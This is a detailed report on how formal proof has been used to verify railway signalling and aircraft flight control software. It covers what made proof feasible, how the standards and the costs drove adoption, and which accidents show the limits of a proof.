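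In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues reported that unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied an invariant for each loop. Engineers still write these invariants by hand, with help from a library of several hundred examples. For the component that contains the status function, people wrote 22% of the design, code and verification data, and programs generated the rest. These shares are a poor measure of the effort saved, since a program can produce pages of text in seconds and the 22% may have taken most of the original effort.

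Airbus had not met its 75% target. Brahmi and colleagues were "very confident" of reaching 50% on the first two projects, but had no definite productivity measurements. Their figures are good evidence that unit proof can cover most of a real program, but the saving is only a forecast by people who had designed the process.

Dassault-Aviation gives a smaller and more precise estimate. Since 2004 it has experimented with using proof to show that the flight control software of its Falcon jets copes with abnormal inputs. The company had found that tests for this would be expensive and inconclusive, so control engineers used to justify the program's assertions by hand, which took about one person-month for each release.

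A specialist now needs about a person-month to set up Frama-C and add a few extra assertions about the mathematical functions. The tools then prove the assertions automatically. The first release saves no time because the setup takes as long as the old analysis. For later releases, the team that checks the models can rerun the proofs, which Moy and Ledinot estimate saves about one person-month per release. A major change to an algorithm can require revising the extra assertions. Since Dassault-Aviation had never tested these properties, its experience shows that proof can reduce manual analysis, but not how many tests proof can replace.

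Less information is available about the years since 2018. Brahmi and colleagues said that two large projects would use the Airbus process next, the Flight Warning Computer of the A320 family and the ATR Multi-Function Computer. CompCert has been qualified for the ATR computer, which suggests that at least one of those plans went ahead. Airbus doesn't appear to have published results from either project, or to have said whether it achieved the 50% saving.

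Testing is still an accepted route to certification, even for the most critical software. Collins Aerospace developed the Boeing 777X flight control system at level A, and Rapita Systems' *Collins Flight Control Group Case Study* describes how Collins had to produce coverage evidence for it, including MC/DC.

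## Which features of the software made proof possible?

Most successful projects met nearly all the candidate conditions at once, so projects where proof failed or took much more work are better evidence of which conditions mattered. Airbus has published accounts of several such projects, including attempts to use model checking on flight control designs and Astrée on programs it wasn't built for. Rockwell Collins has described two decades of its own trials.

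### Bounded inputs

A proof has to cover every input the software might receive, so engineers need to know what those inputs are. For example, a program that calculates `100 / (speed + 1)` can divide safely if `speed` is always between 0 and 400. If nobody can give a range, the proof must also cover −1, where the program would divide by zero, so the proof fails.

Train software mostly has simple inputs. Lecomte and colleagues explain that an interlocking works with true-or-false values and the braking calculation with whole numbers.

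The possible inputs are harder to specify for flight control. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues) describes an attempt to prove that the A380's software never extends the ground spoilers in flight. Which sensor readings can occur together depends on how the aircraft moves, and a model checker can't handle a full model of flight. The engineers therefore set ranges for the numerical inputs and ruled out only the most obviously impossible combinations. To keep the problem small, they also assumed that no sensor fails, the computer never resets and all the wheels turn at the same speed.

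These choices had two drawbacks. The remaining impossible inputs can produce false alarms, so an avionics expert has to work out whether each counterexample could happen on a real aircraft. The proof also doesn't cover real situations that break its assumptions, such as sensors failing or wheels turning at different speeds.

Some inputs come from other software. Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, present AstréeA, an extension of Astrée for programs in which several tasks share memory. These programs rely on an operating system, which AstréeA doesn't read, so the team wrote 3,900 lines of simplified C to stand in for 66 operating system functions. The stand-ins allow anything the operating system's specification permits. For example, a request may succeed or time out, and a message from another program may contain any value. The stand-ins also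 check that the application calls each function correctly.

In a separate experiment, the team analysed part of an operating system, assuming only that applications call it correctly, but in any order. Each analysis therefore checks the assumptions made in the other. In principle, engineers can use this approach to prove limits on a component's inputs, though both analyses still gave alarms here.

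### Exact properties

A tool can check a property only if someone has stated it mathematically. Astrée takes its properties from the C standard, so its users don't have to write them. This suited Airbus, which had no formal specifications when it began looking for tools in 2001, according to Mauborgne's course slides, *ASTRÉE: Abstract Interpretation in Practice*.

Properties of the aircraft itself are harder to state. To prove that the spoilers never extend in flight, Bochot and colleagues had to define "flying" using only the values available to the software. The software already calculates whether the aircraft is on the ground, but they couldn't use that result. Here is a made-up version of the problem:

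```
on_ground := wheel_speed > 50
extend    := on_ground and armed
```

The property "if `extend` is true, `on_ground` is true" follows from the second line alone, so it would hold even if the first line were wrong and the aircraft were in the air. The engineers needed a definition of flying that didn't depend on the code they were checking. Testers don't have this difficulty, because a flight simulator records the aircraft's position independently of that code.

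An earlier Airbus experiment had a similar weakness. Engineers checked 135 detailed requirements for three flight control functions of the A400M. This took two to three times as long as testing the design and was no better at finding errors. Bochot and colleagues suggest that the requirements were too similar to the design, so checking one against the other revealed little. To be useful, a property has to be exact and contain information that isn't already in the code.

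Engineers also need to know when they have checked enough properties. The largest example in *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) is Rockwell Collins's window manager, which controls what information appears on each cockpit display. Engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. In their experience, checking more properties always finds more errors, and they knew of no measure like structural coverage that would show when to stop.

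### Restricted code

Line 14's software and Astrée's original family of programs both run as one task that nothing interrupts. If several tasks share memory, an analyser has to allow for one task changing a value while another is using it:

```
task A:   if n > 0 then y := 100 / n
task B:   n := 0
```

Task A looks safe, but task B may run between the test and the division. Checking every possible order of steps would take too long, so AstréeA works in rounds. It first analyses each task alone and records the values that the task may write to shared variables. It then analyses each task again, assuming that the other tasks' values may appear at any moment, and repeats this until it finds no new values. It raises an alarm for task A because `n` may be zero by the time of the division. If both tasks had to hold the same lock while using `n`, task B couldn't change `n` between the test and the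 division, and AstréeA would take this into account and raise no alarm.

This method loses some information. One program measured elapsed time by subtracting an earlier clock reading from the current one, while another task updated the clock. An analyser that tracks only the clock's range must allow for a negative result. The team therefore extended AstréeA to recognise variables that other tasks can only increase.

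Miné and Delmas report these results for Airbus programs:

| Program | Lines of C | Tasks | Alarms | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit application, first aircraft | 2.1 million | 15 | 1,095 | 24 hours |
| Cockpit application, second aircraft, earlier version | 1.9 million | 11 | 8,573 | 154 hours |
| The same application, later version | 2.1–2.2 million | 11 | 10,735 | 160 hours |
| Part of a maintenance program | 32,000 | 7 | 865 | 50 minutes |
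| Part of the cockpit display platform | 33,000 | 4 | 932 | 35 hours |

By comparison, Astrée analysed 700,000 lines of the A380's code in six hours without a false alarm, according to Mauborgne's slides. AstréeA raised many alarms on every program in the table, so it did not prove any of them free of run-time errors.

Regular code still helped. In the first cockpit application, AstréeA raised about one alarm per 125 lines of handwritten code and one per 5,000 lines of generated code. Miné and Delmas considered one per 500 lines of handwritten code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code acceptable for such software, which is less critical than flight control.

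Even these programs followed strict rules. They created all their tasks at the start, allocated no memory while running and used no recursion. They also ran on a single processor core, which always ran the highest-priority task that was ready. Miné points out in *AstréeA* that the applications depended on this scheduling to work correctly, so the analyser had to take it into account.

The simplicity of flight control software was partly deliberate. Miné and Delmas explain that Airbus runs its most critical systems on dedicated computers with simple designs so that they are easier to verify. Airbus engineers hadn't changed the code to suit Astrée, however.

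Non-linear arithmetic, such as multiplying variables together, is another obstacle. Bochot and colleagues report 12 model-checking experiments on the design of an A340 flight control computer. The tool completed eight, including all three that involved only true-or-false logic on one processor with a single cycle time. Four experiments included numerical calculations, and three of those failed because the calculations were non-linear. The other failure involved several processors with unsynchronised clocks.

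The ground spoiler function is mostly true-or-false logic, but it also contains counters that measure time. The model checker couldn't finish checking the corrected design until engineers added some intermediate facts, which they proved separately, and even then it took about 48 hours. The effort was worthwhile because an earlier version had a flaw that tests on the design missed and Airbus found only later, in the laboratory. The model checker found that flaw and a second way for it to cause the spoilers to extend in flight. Both cases required unusual flight paths that the early tests hadn't covered.

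Rockwell Collins reached a similar limit with software that calculates commands for the six control surfaces of an unmanned aircraft. The model checker couldn't handle floating-point numbers, so the engineers converted them to integers and lost some precision. They found five errors, but the analysis was no longer sound, so it couldn't show that no others remained.

Astrée can analyse programs full of floating-point arithmetic because it only has to show that results stay within limits, which is easier than showing that they are right. So how much engineers must restrict the code depends on what they want to prove about it.

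In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller reports that every system Rockwell Collins examined had large parts containing only true-or-false values, short lists of options and a few small integers. These parts often gave developers the most trouble. Engineers could sometimes enlarge them with a small design change, such as comparing the altitude with a threshold elsewhere and passing on only the answer. This helps because a 32-bit number can multiply the number of states by 4.3 billion, while a yes-or-no answer can only double it.

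One trial compared model checking with testing on similar logic, which managed backup components in another unmanned aircraft. The model-checking team found 12 errors, none of which could affect flight safety, and the testers found none. But the test programme wasn't comprehensive, and Rockwell Collins's two accounts disagree about how much time the testers spent. Miller writes that they spent almost 50% more time than the model-checking team, while Miller and colleagues write that they spent almost half as much. If the second account is right, the comparison was much less fair to testing.

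### Stable requirements

A proof applies to one version of the specification and one version of the code. If either changes faster than engineers can redo the proof, they never have a proof of the current software.

There is little evidence that requirements were stable from the start. On Line 14, RATP's validation team raised 400 criticisms of the written specifications. Matra doesn't appear to have published how often it changed its B models during development. The software remained at version 1.0 for years afterwards, but that shows only that it was stable once finished.

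Writing a formal specification can reveal what needs to change. When engineers specified Rockwell Collins's AAMP5 processor, they exposed ambiguities that led its designers to find two errors before anyone attempted a proof. In the trial that compared model checking with testing, two of the 12 errors led to changes in the requirements. Some of the stability in successful projects therefore probably came from formalising requirements early.

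The window manager shows that proof can also keep up with a changing design. Its developers sometimes changed the model daily. Rockwell Collins had built software that translated their diagrams directly into the model checker's language, so nobody had to maintain a separate formal model. At first the translation needed much manual work, but once it was automatic and took only minutes, the developers began writing their own properties. By the end of the project they were checking these properties after every design change. Miller calls this "regression proof", after the regression tests that programmers rerun whenever they change a program. He advises engineers to write properties that don't depend on the internal structure of the design, so that the properties remain valid when the design changes.

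CLEARSY had less success when it used Event-B to design computer chips with STMicroelectronics. Engineers had to specify each chip dozens of times in increasing detail, and a change could affect many of those versions. Lecomte and colleagues report that one model went through 190 iterations and five major reorganisations. The resulting designs passed their tests, but no one adopted the method long-term. Lecomte and colleagues blame the number of iterations, the difficult notation and the need for their best specialists.

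Software also changes after it enters service. According to Mauborgne's slides, Airbus maintains its aircraft for more than 20 years and regularly patches their software. Users can keep their instructions to Astrée in a separate file, which AbsInt designed to remain usable when the program changes. For the later version of the second cockpit application, engineers had to change only about 5% of the instructions they had given AstréeA.

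Requirements can change during development as long as engineers can redo a proof faster than the software changes. The design can change daily if redoing the proof is automatic, but it needs to change much less often if people have to rewrite several levels of a model.

### Specialised tools and trained staff

Astrée succeeded on flight control code because it suited one family of programs. Delmas and Souyris also tried it on a program at the edge of that family. This program converts data from one format to another, using little floating-point arithmetic but many tables.

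One table gives, for each of 52 messages, a starting position in a second table and the number of entries to read from there. The starting positions go up to 1,117 and the numbers of entries up to 342. Astrée combined the two maximums, which gave a possible read at position 1,117 + 341 = 1,458. Everything after position 1,118 is filler, so Astrée warned about an invalid value. This was a false alarm, because the message that starts at position 1,117 has only two entries.

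The user set Astrée to analyse each message separately. It then found the correct limit on the sum of the two numbers but still gave the alarm, because its range calculation didn't make full use of the information in the octagons. No setting could fix this, so Astrée's developers had to improve the tool.

Comparing the two cockpit applications comes closer to separating the tool's effect from the program's. They have a similar structure and share about 20% of their handwritten code. The researchers had spent longer adapting AstréeA to the first, which reduced its alarms from more than 12,000 to 1,095. On the second, AstréeA raised about eight times as many alarms and took six times as long to run. Miné and Delmas attribute the difference to the extra work on the first, though the programs also differ in other ways.

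Most people using these tools don't need to be specialists. Lecomte and colleagues say that a B project needs one expert, usually with a doctorate, and a team of software engineers comfortable with abstraction, for whom an introductory course and close support during the first months are enough. Miller reports that engineers at Rockwell Collins learned to use the simpler model checkers in a couple of days, with continued help. He also found it easier to teach product developers the tools than to teach experts in proof about the product.

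Proof took 308 hours per instruction for the AAMP5 processor, but about 38 for a later one, the AAMP-FV. Rockwell Collins had designed the AAMP-FV to be easier to verify, with 80 instructions instead of 209. The engineers were also more experienced, reused earlier proof libraries, wrote the specifications themselves and proved many similar instructions. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the simpler design from that of better tools and training.

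The railway industry had to create its own tools. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) lists RATP, SNCF and the French transport research institute INRETS as major investors in B.

### Can the system stop safely?

A stopped train is nearly always safe, so the software can respond to most problems by stopping the train. If a sensor reading is missing or out of range, for example, engineers don't have to specify how to continue safely with bad data. This makes it easier to limit the inputs and state exact properties.

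An aircraft in flight has no safe state equivalent to a stopped train. Extending the ground spoilers in the air is dangerous, but if they don't extend after landing, the wheels brake less effectively. A program that never extended them would satisfy the property that Bochot and colleagues checked, but the aircraft might run off the end of the runway. The full specification therefore has to cover both when the spoilers must extend and when they must not.

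Aircraft designers rely on backups instead. If a component fails, the window manager sends the most important information to a suitable display. This makes the specification longer, but the extra logic is mostly true-or-false, which model checkers handle well. In the trial on backup components, the errors tended to involve several failures close together, which testers would have found very hard to reproduce.

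Proof doesn't require a safe state, because Airbus has proved properties of flight control software that has none. A safe state may help explain why the railway proofs cover more of the program at once. On Line 14, engineers proved what the whole safety program calculates, while Airbus used unit proof to prove such requirements only one function at a time. But railway software also avoids floating-point arithmetic, which could explain the difference equally well.

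### The five conditions compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the published accounts, and a question mark means the evidence is missing. For Astrée and AstréeA, the requirements count as stable because the C standard supplies them. The window manager is the only clear success in the table that lacks one of the conditions.

| Case | Bounded inputs | Exact properties | Restricted code | Stable requirements | Specialised tools and trained staff | Result |
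|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14, B method | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | All lemmas proved |
| Flight control code, Astrée | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No false alarms |
| Data-formatting program, Astrée | ? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Few false alarms, with help from the developers |
| Cockpit applications, AstréeA | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 1,095 to 10,735 alarms |
| Ground spoilers, model checking | Partly | With difficulty | Mostly | ? | Partly | Proved under simplifying assumptions |
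| Window manager, model checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 98 errors found and corrected |
| Control surface commands, model checking | ? | Partly | No | ? | Partly | Five errors found, no proof |
| Chip design, Event-B | ? | Yes | ? | No | Partly | Designs passed tests, method not adopted |

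## Did regulators, customers or costs drive adoption?

The two remaining conditions, accepted evidence and lower cost than testing, depend on the people who approve the software and pay for it. It is tempting to assume that regulators forced both industries to use proof. But a "mandate" for formal methods can mean any of three things:

- A rule requires developers to use proof.
- A rule requires strong evidence of safety, and developers choose how to provide it.
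- A customer requires proof in a contract.

The rules for railway signalling and airliner software require strong evidence but not proof. RATP, the customer, demanded proof for the Paris metro, and Airbus chose to use it for its own software.

The dates also make regulation an unlikely cause. Line 14 opened in 1998. The first version of EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software, dates from 2001, according to *EN 50716*, a set of slides from the software company Ansys (Privat, 2025). Airbus began using unit proof in 2002, nine years before DO-178C recognised it. Suppliers may have seen drafts of the railway standard, but companies in both industries used proof before the rules were final.

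### What the railway standards require

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, has replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). Its members had to withdraw conflicting national standards by 30 October 2026. Software developed under EN 50128 remains acceptable in new projects.

EN 50716 has five levels, from Basic Integrity up to safety integrity level (SIL) 4. Privat lists interlockings and automatic train protection at SIL 3 or 4. At SIL 4, a function may fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. For each level, CENELEC ranks techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or gives no recommendation. Formal techniques appear in three places:

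| Technique in EN 50716 | SIL 1–2 | SIL 3–4 | What developers may use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods for modelling | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Any of nine others, such as data flow diagrams |
| Formal proof of a component | Recommended | Highly recommended | Static analysis |
| Formal proof of data | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Tests, checklists and reviews |

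Developers can leave out a "highly recommended" technique if they record why they used something else. They don't have to record a reason if they use one of the approved combinations, which the assessor must accept as valid. To check a component at SIL 3 or 4, for example, they can combine testing and a measure of test coverage with either formal proof or static analysis. In this standard, static analysis includes people walking through the code together. A supplier can therefore comply at the highest level without using formal proof.

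EN 50716 requires testing at SIL 3 and 4 even for components that developers have proved, so on this point it gives less credit for proof than DO-178C does. In practice, railway companies have replaced some tests with proof. Boulanger, in slides about complying with the 2011 edition of EN 50128, lists component tests and software integration tests among these. He also lists questions that developers still had to settle, such as what takes the place of test coverage and how to show that a set of proved properties covers the whole model.

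The 2011 edition of the railway software standard EN 50128 recommended formal methods at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended them at SIL 3 and 4, for requirements, architecture and design. It also accepted alternatives, so a developer could specify the requirements of a SIL 4 system with decision tables, which list the right output for each combination of conditions.

The new standard's rankings hardly support Privat's description of it as emphasising formal methods. CENELEC raised formal methods to "highly recommended" at SIL 1 and 2, but it did the same for most of the alternatives and removed the separate entries for formal methods in requirements, architecture and design. It also writes that developers seldom prove a property for every possible input, and that the exceptions are critical parts of systems on which safety depends.

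The use of formal proof to check track data is a good test of whether the standard drives adoption. None of the standard's approved combinations for data includes formal proof, yet its use has become routine on metros. Suppliers had a practical reason to adopt it, since it saves months of checking by hand.

### A customer that could insist

RATP's experience with SACEM showed that testing could miss dangerous errors. Bonvoisin reports that RATP then decided to use formal methods systematically. It required them for Line 14 and later made it policy to ask for them in calls for tender.

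Since 2002, French law has required the builders of an urban rail system to disclose the whole safety argument, compare the system with a reference system and have an independent body assess it against the regulations, the European standards and the state of the art. RATP went further than the law required because it decided that it still had to judge safety for itself. It kept its own assessment team, which is now an accredited inspection body, and promoted formal methods as far as possible.

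Even RATP did not always get proof from its suppliers. Bonvoisin lists six train control projects from 1998 to 2014. In the first four, formal proof was part of the safety case, the argument that the system is safe enough to run. For the other two, from 2013 and 2014, suppliers wrote the software with the modelling tool SCADE instead of B. In those two, proof appears only in RATP's own safety assessment.

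Few customers could do this. RATP buys new systems repeatedly, runs them for decades and employs engineers who can judge a proof. *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (Lecomte, 2020) lists explanations that companies often give for not using formal methods more, including that the market doesn't explicitly require them, that trained employees are lacking and that the methods are difficult to fit into existing ways of working.

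RATP's demand explains why Matra used B on Line 14 better than it explains why Matra's successor, Siemens, kept using B for other customers. Those customers may also have asked for it, but Siemens's engineers give cost as a reason for continuing. RATP seems to have paid for the difficult first project, after which the supplier had trained staff, working tools and models it could reuse.

### Permission was not enough

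Every manufacturer of airliner software faces the same standard, DO-178C, which has allowed proof to replace tests since 2011. If lack of permission had been the main obstacle, many companies should have started replacing tests then.

Airbus was an exception in adopting formal methods under the earlier standard, DO-178B. *Mending the Gap*, a NASA presentation by Hayhurst from that period, describes the industry as hesitant to adopt them, with few developers using them for certification credit.

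In 2013, Moy and Ledinot expected new projects to get the same benefits as Airbus and Dassault-Aviation now that the standard explicitly supported proof. But Moy reported in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017) that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, the supplement on formal methods. He works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools, so he had no obvious reason to play down their success. His report is consistent with Airbus's experience, because Airbus obtained its certification credit under the old standard.

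In Moy's view, the main obstacle was a lack of agreement on how to apply DO-333, despite its committee's efforts to explain it. Another was that, according to *You keep using that word* (2015), most avionics developers were unfamiliar with formal methods and most developers of formal tools were unfamiliar with certification. A company that uses testing also knows what the authority will accept, whereas the first company to try a new kind of evidence has to work this out with the authority while its competitors wait and learn from the result.

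Moy's statement is out of date, because Airbus described a process built around proof in 2018 and the compiler CompCert earned certification credit on an ATR computer in early 2026. There doesn't appear to be a newer survey of certification projects, so it is hard to say how common proof is now. Published cases probably understate how much companies use formal methods. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* points out that companies routinely use proprietary formal systems without publishing much about them. Some also call the technology by other names, such as model-based development. But using a formal tool to find errors is much more common than replacing tests with proofs, and Airbus is still the only manufacturer with a well-documented record of replacing tests with proofs on airliners.

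Airbus and its competitors were subject to the same rule, so the rule can't explain why Airbus replaced tests and most of the others did not. The authority's acceptance still mattered, because without it Airbus would have had to run the tests as well.

### When proof is cheaper

Suppose it costs S to introduce proof on a product, including tools, training and tool qualification. For each release of the software, proving costs p and the tests that the proof replaces would have cost t. After n releases, proof is cheaper if

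S + np < nt, so n > S / (t − p).

For example, if S is 24 person-months, p is 2 and t is 5, proof breaks even after eight releases and saves three person-months on each later release. A product that is replaced after three releases never recovers the initial effort. If the authority gives no credit for the proof, the developers must still run all the tests and spend an extra S + np, however many releases there are. This kind of saving therefore requires the authority to accept the proof as evidence. On SACEM, for example, the companies paid for both the formal work and the full testing.

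The published figures mostly show how much verification costs, and so how much money there is to save. Moy and Ledinot, citing a NASA call for research proposals, write that avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities, or 87.5% of the total. Brahmi and colleagues at Airbus put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software and report that the share was growing. Both figures describe processes based mainly on tests and reviews, and neither compares the cost of testing with the cost of proof.

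Costs also rise steeply with the safety level. Privat estimates that if software with no safety role costs 100, SIL 2 software costs 150 and SIL 4 software at least 350. He doesn't explain how he reached these figures, and Ansys markets tools as a way to reduce such costs. But if the figures are roughly right, a method that saves verification effort is worth most at the levels where railway suppliers have used B.

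Siemens makes the strongest claim about the cost of proof itself. Dollé and his colleague Didier Essamé wrote in 2006 that building software with B was no more expensive than conventional methods, and cheaper over the whole process from specification to validation. They based this on the company's experience and gave no figures in their summary. Siemens already had its tools and trained staff by then, so the claim is weak evidence of what a newcomer would pay. Siemens's decision to keep using B is better evidence than the statement because the company was spending its own money, although returning to conventional development would also have had a cost.

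Dassault-Aviation's figures fit the formula, although its proofs replace human analysis rather than tests. The company estimates that both S and the saving per release are about one person-month, so it has a net saving from the second release.

Trains and aircraft stay in service long enough for their software to go through many releases. Boulanger asks what documents a railway company would need to maintain its software for 40 years. RATP lost interest in one type of computerised interlocking partly because the computers would last no more than 20 years. It also disliked depending on one supplier for the software. It instead began researching interlockings built from new safety relays, and adapted its proof tools to check the relay diagrams.

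Companies also have more reason to pay for formal proof when they receive the savings themselves. Airbus develops much of its avionics software itself and maintains it for decades. A supplier that sells a system once at a fixed price has less reason to spend more at the start to reduce someone else's maintenance costs. Siemens and Alstom reuse the same models on many metros, so they can benefit from the initial spending on each new line, as Airbus can on each new release.

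### Who paid for the tools

Much of the early investment came from public bodies. RATP and SNCF, the state-owned operators that helped pay for the B toolkit, expected to buy safety systems for decades, so they could benefit even if the toolkit never made money.

Aviation also relied on public research. Astrée came from the École Normale Supérieure. Researchers at CEA and Inria, also French public institutes, wrote the specification language that Airbus uses for its contracts in Frama-C. Dassault-Aviation had been interested in formal methods since 1989. *ESTEREL* describes three industrial-size studies in which the company's engineers used a language for control software. They worked with the public research team that was developing the language, from Inria and the École des Mines de Paris.

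In the United States, NASA funded work on the problem Moy identified, the lack of agreed ways to use the new rules. It paid for the worked examples by Cofer and Miller and for simulated qualifications of formal tools. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* lists the model checker Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation tool CodeHawk among those tools. NASA published the results so that developers and authorities could use them.

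Companies still paid to adapt the tools. Airbus, for example, wrote its own specification languages. But when a manufacturer compares proof with testing, it normally leaves out what others spent on the underlying research. Proof can be cheaper than testing for Siemens or Airbus even if the public investment took much longer to repay. A company that had to create such tools alone would face a much larger S.

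## What can go wrong when the software is proved?

Engineers can prove a program correct and still end up with an unsafe train or aircraft, because a proof only compares the program with its specification under stated assumptions. Failures can enter in five places:

| Where the failure enters | What a proof still shows | What else protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing requirements | The code does what the requirements ask | Safety analysis, system-level proof, tests of the whole system |
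| False assumptions about the surroundings | The property holds while the assumptions do | Justifying each assumption, backup sensors, tests on real equipment |
| Wrong data | The property holds for any data that meet the stated conditions | Formal data validation, comparison with the real track or terrain |
| Compiler or hardware faults | The source code is right | Verified compilers, coded processors, duplicate data, tests on the real computer |
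| Properties nobody set out to prove | Nothing about those properties | Other analysis tools, tests, runtime monitors |

The accidents below illustrate these types of failure. Investigators don't appear to have described any of the software involved as formally verified, so the accidents are not failures of proof.

### Wrong requirements: Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), says that the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

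The flight control computers had commanded the dive. They receive the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from three separate units. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down. On this flight one unit sent brief false values, or spikes. It had probably labelled one measurement as another, so that an altitude, for example, might arrive as an angle.

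The software could cope with a single spike. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
if units 1 and 2 both agree with the other readings
then use the average of units 1 and 2
else use the last good value for 1.2 seconds,
     then take a new value
```

Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 briefly reports 50. The computer ignores the spike and keeps using 2. If unit 1 is back to normal 1.2 seconds later, nothing happens. But if another spike arrives at that moment, the computer takes it as the new value. It averages 50 and 2 to get 26 degrees, so it pushes the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening.

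Airbus had introduced this flaw while fixing another problem. The software originally handled these readings the way the A320's did, without the 1.2-second wait. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, two of the three readings were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one. Airbus redesigned this part of the software, then reviewed, simulated and tested the new version without finding the flaw.

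Its safety analysts had recognised that false angles could cause a dive the pilots couldn't counteract. But the only cause they identified was two units giving wrong values at once. They had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. The supplier's list of ways the unit could fail didn't include repeated spikes.

Unit proof, which Airbus only began using about ten years later, probably wouldn't have helped. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the code from them automatically. The code did what the requirements specified, so a proof comparing the two would have succeeded.

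Trying to prove a different property could have revealed the flaw. ATSB (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit can't affect it. The corresponding property is that the computer uses an angle close to the true one whenever two of the three readings are right. A model checker would find the case with two spikes if engineers allowed the third unit to send any value at any time, but not if they allowed it to fail only in the ways on the supplier's list. The A380 spoiler proof had the same kind of gap, because it assumed that no sensor fails.

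The certification rules classed the dive as a "hazardous" failure rather than a "catastrophic" one, and so allowed it to happen up to about once in 10 million flight hours. It was the only such case in 28 million hours on the A330 and A340, so the aircraft met its official safety target despite the flaw.

### False assumptions: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A function called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down if the angle of attack became too large. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

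The MCAS software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. A proof about the code would not have tested that assumption. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the control column.

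Assumptions about other machines can fail too. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, cites an incident in which an aircraft retracted its slats during take-off because false signals indicated that the thrust reversers had unlatched. Slats are panels at the front of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed, so retracting them during take-off is dangerous, though it may make sense after landing if the thrust reversers really are in use. Rushby explains that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

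### Wrong data

According to Rushby, investigators partly attributed the 1997 crash of Korean Air Flight 801 in Guam to a misconfigured database on the ground. A proof of the program that used the database would not have covered the database's contents.

Formal data validation can catch many such errors, but only if the data break a stated rule. On the French high-speed line where the signalling displayed 170 km/h instead of 100, both numbers would have satisfied a rule that every limit must lie between 0 and 320 km/h. Catching the error would have required a rule for calculating the limit from the type of switch, and someone would still have had to check that the database listed the right type.

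### A flipped bit: the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Twenty-two people had minor injuries, and the crew landed at Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), suggests that the pitch-down probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer to another.

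Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half the fleet. Regulators ordered airlines to replace version L104 of the computer with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two thirds of the aircraft only needed to go back to the previous software. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* reports that the newer version was meant to make loss of control less likely.

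The cause is still not entirely clear. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". But in a statement about the directive, EASA attributes the weakness to a software update and says it appeared on the JetBlue flight.

Radiation can undermine a proof by changing a single bit in a computer's memory. In the toy train program, a gap of 5 metres is 101 in binary. If a particle flips the bit worth 64, the gap becomes 69, and the program may let the train travel 69 metres when only 5 are clear. The proof relies on the assumption that only the program changes `gap`.

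On Line 14 the coded processor would very probably detect such an error and the train could stop, but an aircraft must recover the correct value to keep flying. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025) describes how engineers did this in the A380's landing gear software. They kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every 0 and 1 reversed. If a particle damages one copy, the other two still match after the program allows for the reversal, so it can restore the damaged one. The landing gear system also had several separate channels, so an error in one didn't affect the others.

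Daniels guesses that the developers of L104 added a new function without protecting its data in this way. If so, a tool that checked the source code for missing copies could have found the mistake, provided someone had specified which data were critical.

### Properties nobody set out to prove

A program can pass one kind of proof and still fail in a way that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose it measures time by adding 0.01 seconds to a single-precision number on every tick. Once the clock passes 32,768 seconds, or about nine hours, neighbouring storable numbers are 1/256 of a second apart. The computer then rounds each step of 0.01 to 3/256, or about 0.0117, so the clock runs 17% fast. Nothing overflows, so an analyser that looks only for run-time errors has nothing to report.

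Airbus researched a separate tool for this problem called Fluctuat, described by Souyris and colleagues. It calculates how far a program's floating-point results can differ from those of exact arithmetic. In 2009 Airbus could use it on libraries of common operations and limited parts of the flight control design, but not on whole programs. Engineers had previously done this analysis by hand, which was slow and error-prone.

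Adding properties reduces this type of failure but can't eliminate it, since people have to think of the properties. Tests sometimes reveal problems nobody was looking for, because testers run the whole system and can notice anything odd.

### The safety record since 1992

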